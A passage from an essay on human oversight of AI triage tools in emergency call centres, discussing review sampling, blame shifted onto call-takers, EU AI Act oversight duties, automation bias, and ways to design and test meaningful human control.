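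Professional standards could fill part of the gap. APCO International and NENA, the two main American associations for emergency communications, published a joint standard for quality reviews in 2015, before the present tools existed. It recommends that centres review at least 2% of their calls, which is a reasonable way to check whether dispatchers follow a script but a poor way to find an AI's misses. If a centre took 100,000 medical calls a year, 1% of them were cardiac arrests and the tool missed 15% of those, a random 2% sample would include about three of the 150 misses. Reviewers would find far more by tracing cases back from hospital and death records to the calls.

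### Final say without control

Companies and services tend to answer worries about dispatch AI by pointing to the human who makes the decision. Critics reply that this person may be blamed despite having had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), arguing that a human operator can absorb the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

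The call-taker in the invented case had perhaps a few seconds to judge the recommendation while still talking to the son. She could not see why the tool had chosen the lowest priority, and she had probably accepted hundreds of similar recommendations without hearing of any harm. But the log records that she pressed "accept", so the company can point to her decision, and the service can say that it trained her.

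Even a skilled call-taker would probably seem to overrule the tool too often. Suppose the tool recommends the lowest priority for 1,000 callers and is wrong about 20 of them. A call-taker who catches half of those errors, and wrongly objects to 5% of the other 980 recommendations, will overrule the tool 59 times and be right 10 times. A supervisor who saw only that 49 of her 59 objections were needless might tell her to trust the tool more, which would lead her to catch fewer of the 20 errors.

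Dispatchers do exercise control, as those in Copenhagen and Sweden did when they went against the software. They can also hear things a model may miss, such as fear in a caller's voice. This is a fair answer to the claim that human control is never real, but it does not show that people overrule the software in the right cases.

A second reply is that the AI Act puts its duties on organisations. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the original proposal for placing little emphasis on the responsibilities of the people who oversee these systems. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that the adopted law is fuller. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. A service that gave the call-taker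 no training or no time has arguably broken Article 26.

That only partly answers the objection. The Act does not stop an employer from disciplining a call-taker, or a court from finding her negligent under national law. A call-taker who is aware of automation bias may also still be unable to resist it. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules requiring human oversight can make a flawed tool look acceptable by promising a check that people cannot provide. Green proposes that public bodies produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt a tool.

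Removing the human would be a poor solution because nobody would then catch any of the 20 errors. Responsibility should instead depend on how much control each party had. The call-taker should answer for ignoring something she heard and had time to act on, and the company and the service for errors she had no realistic chance of catching.

### Seconds, information and authority

Human oversight needs more time when the tool recommends sending less help than when it recommends sending more. With a suspected cardiac arrest there is no time for a review, so the safest design sends help at once and lets the call-taker cancel it after asking again about consciousness and breathing. A recommendation to send less should have no effect until the call-taker has checked it, which could take 30 to 60 seconds. Asking whether the woman with the aching jaw was sweating or short of breath might have taken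 ten seconds. English services allow up to 240 seconds to assess less urgent calls before they must send a vehicle, so call-takers have time to check if managers do not penalise them for using it.

The call-taker also needs information brief enough to absorb while talking. The screen could show the words that led to the recommendation, mark any speech the software could not make out, and give the share of similar recommendations that later proved too low. Between calls, she needs to learn what happened to her patients so that she can judge when to distrust the tool.

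To have authority over the tool, a dispatcher must be able to send a larger response than it recommends without asking permission. Supervisors should judge her overrides by the emergencies they catch as well as the unnecessary trips they cause. Someone on each shift also needs the power to switch the tool off. The AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before most users may act on it, but it has no such rule for giving a patient a low priority. A second check on every call would take too long, so a nurse could check only the calls for which the tool recommends no ambulance.

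A service can test its oversight before a patient depends on it by running simulated calls at realistic speed and workload. The tool would give some wrong recommendations, and the service would count how many the call-takers correct. If they correct only 3 out of 20 wrong recommendations, the service should not count their approval as a safeguard, and it would be hard to justify blaming a call-taker for missing one.
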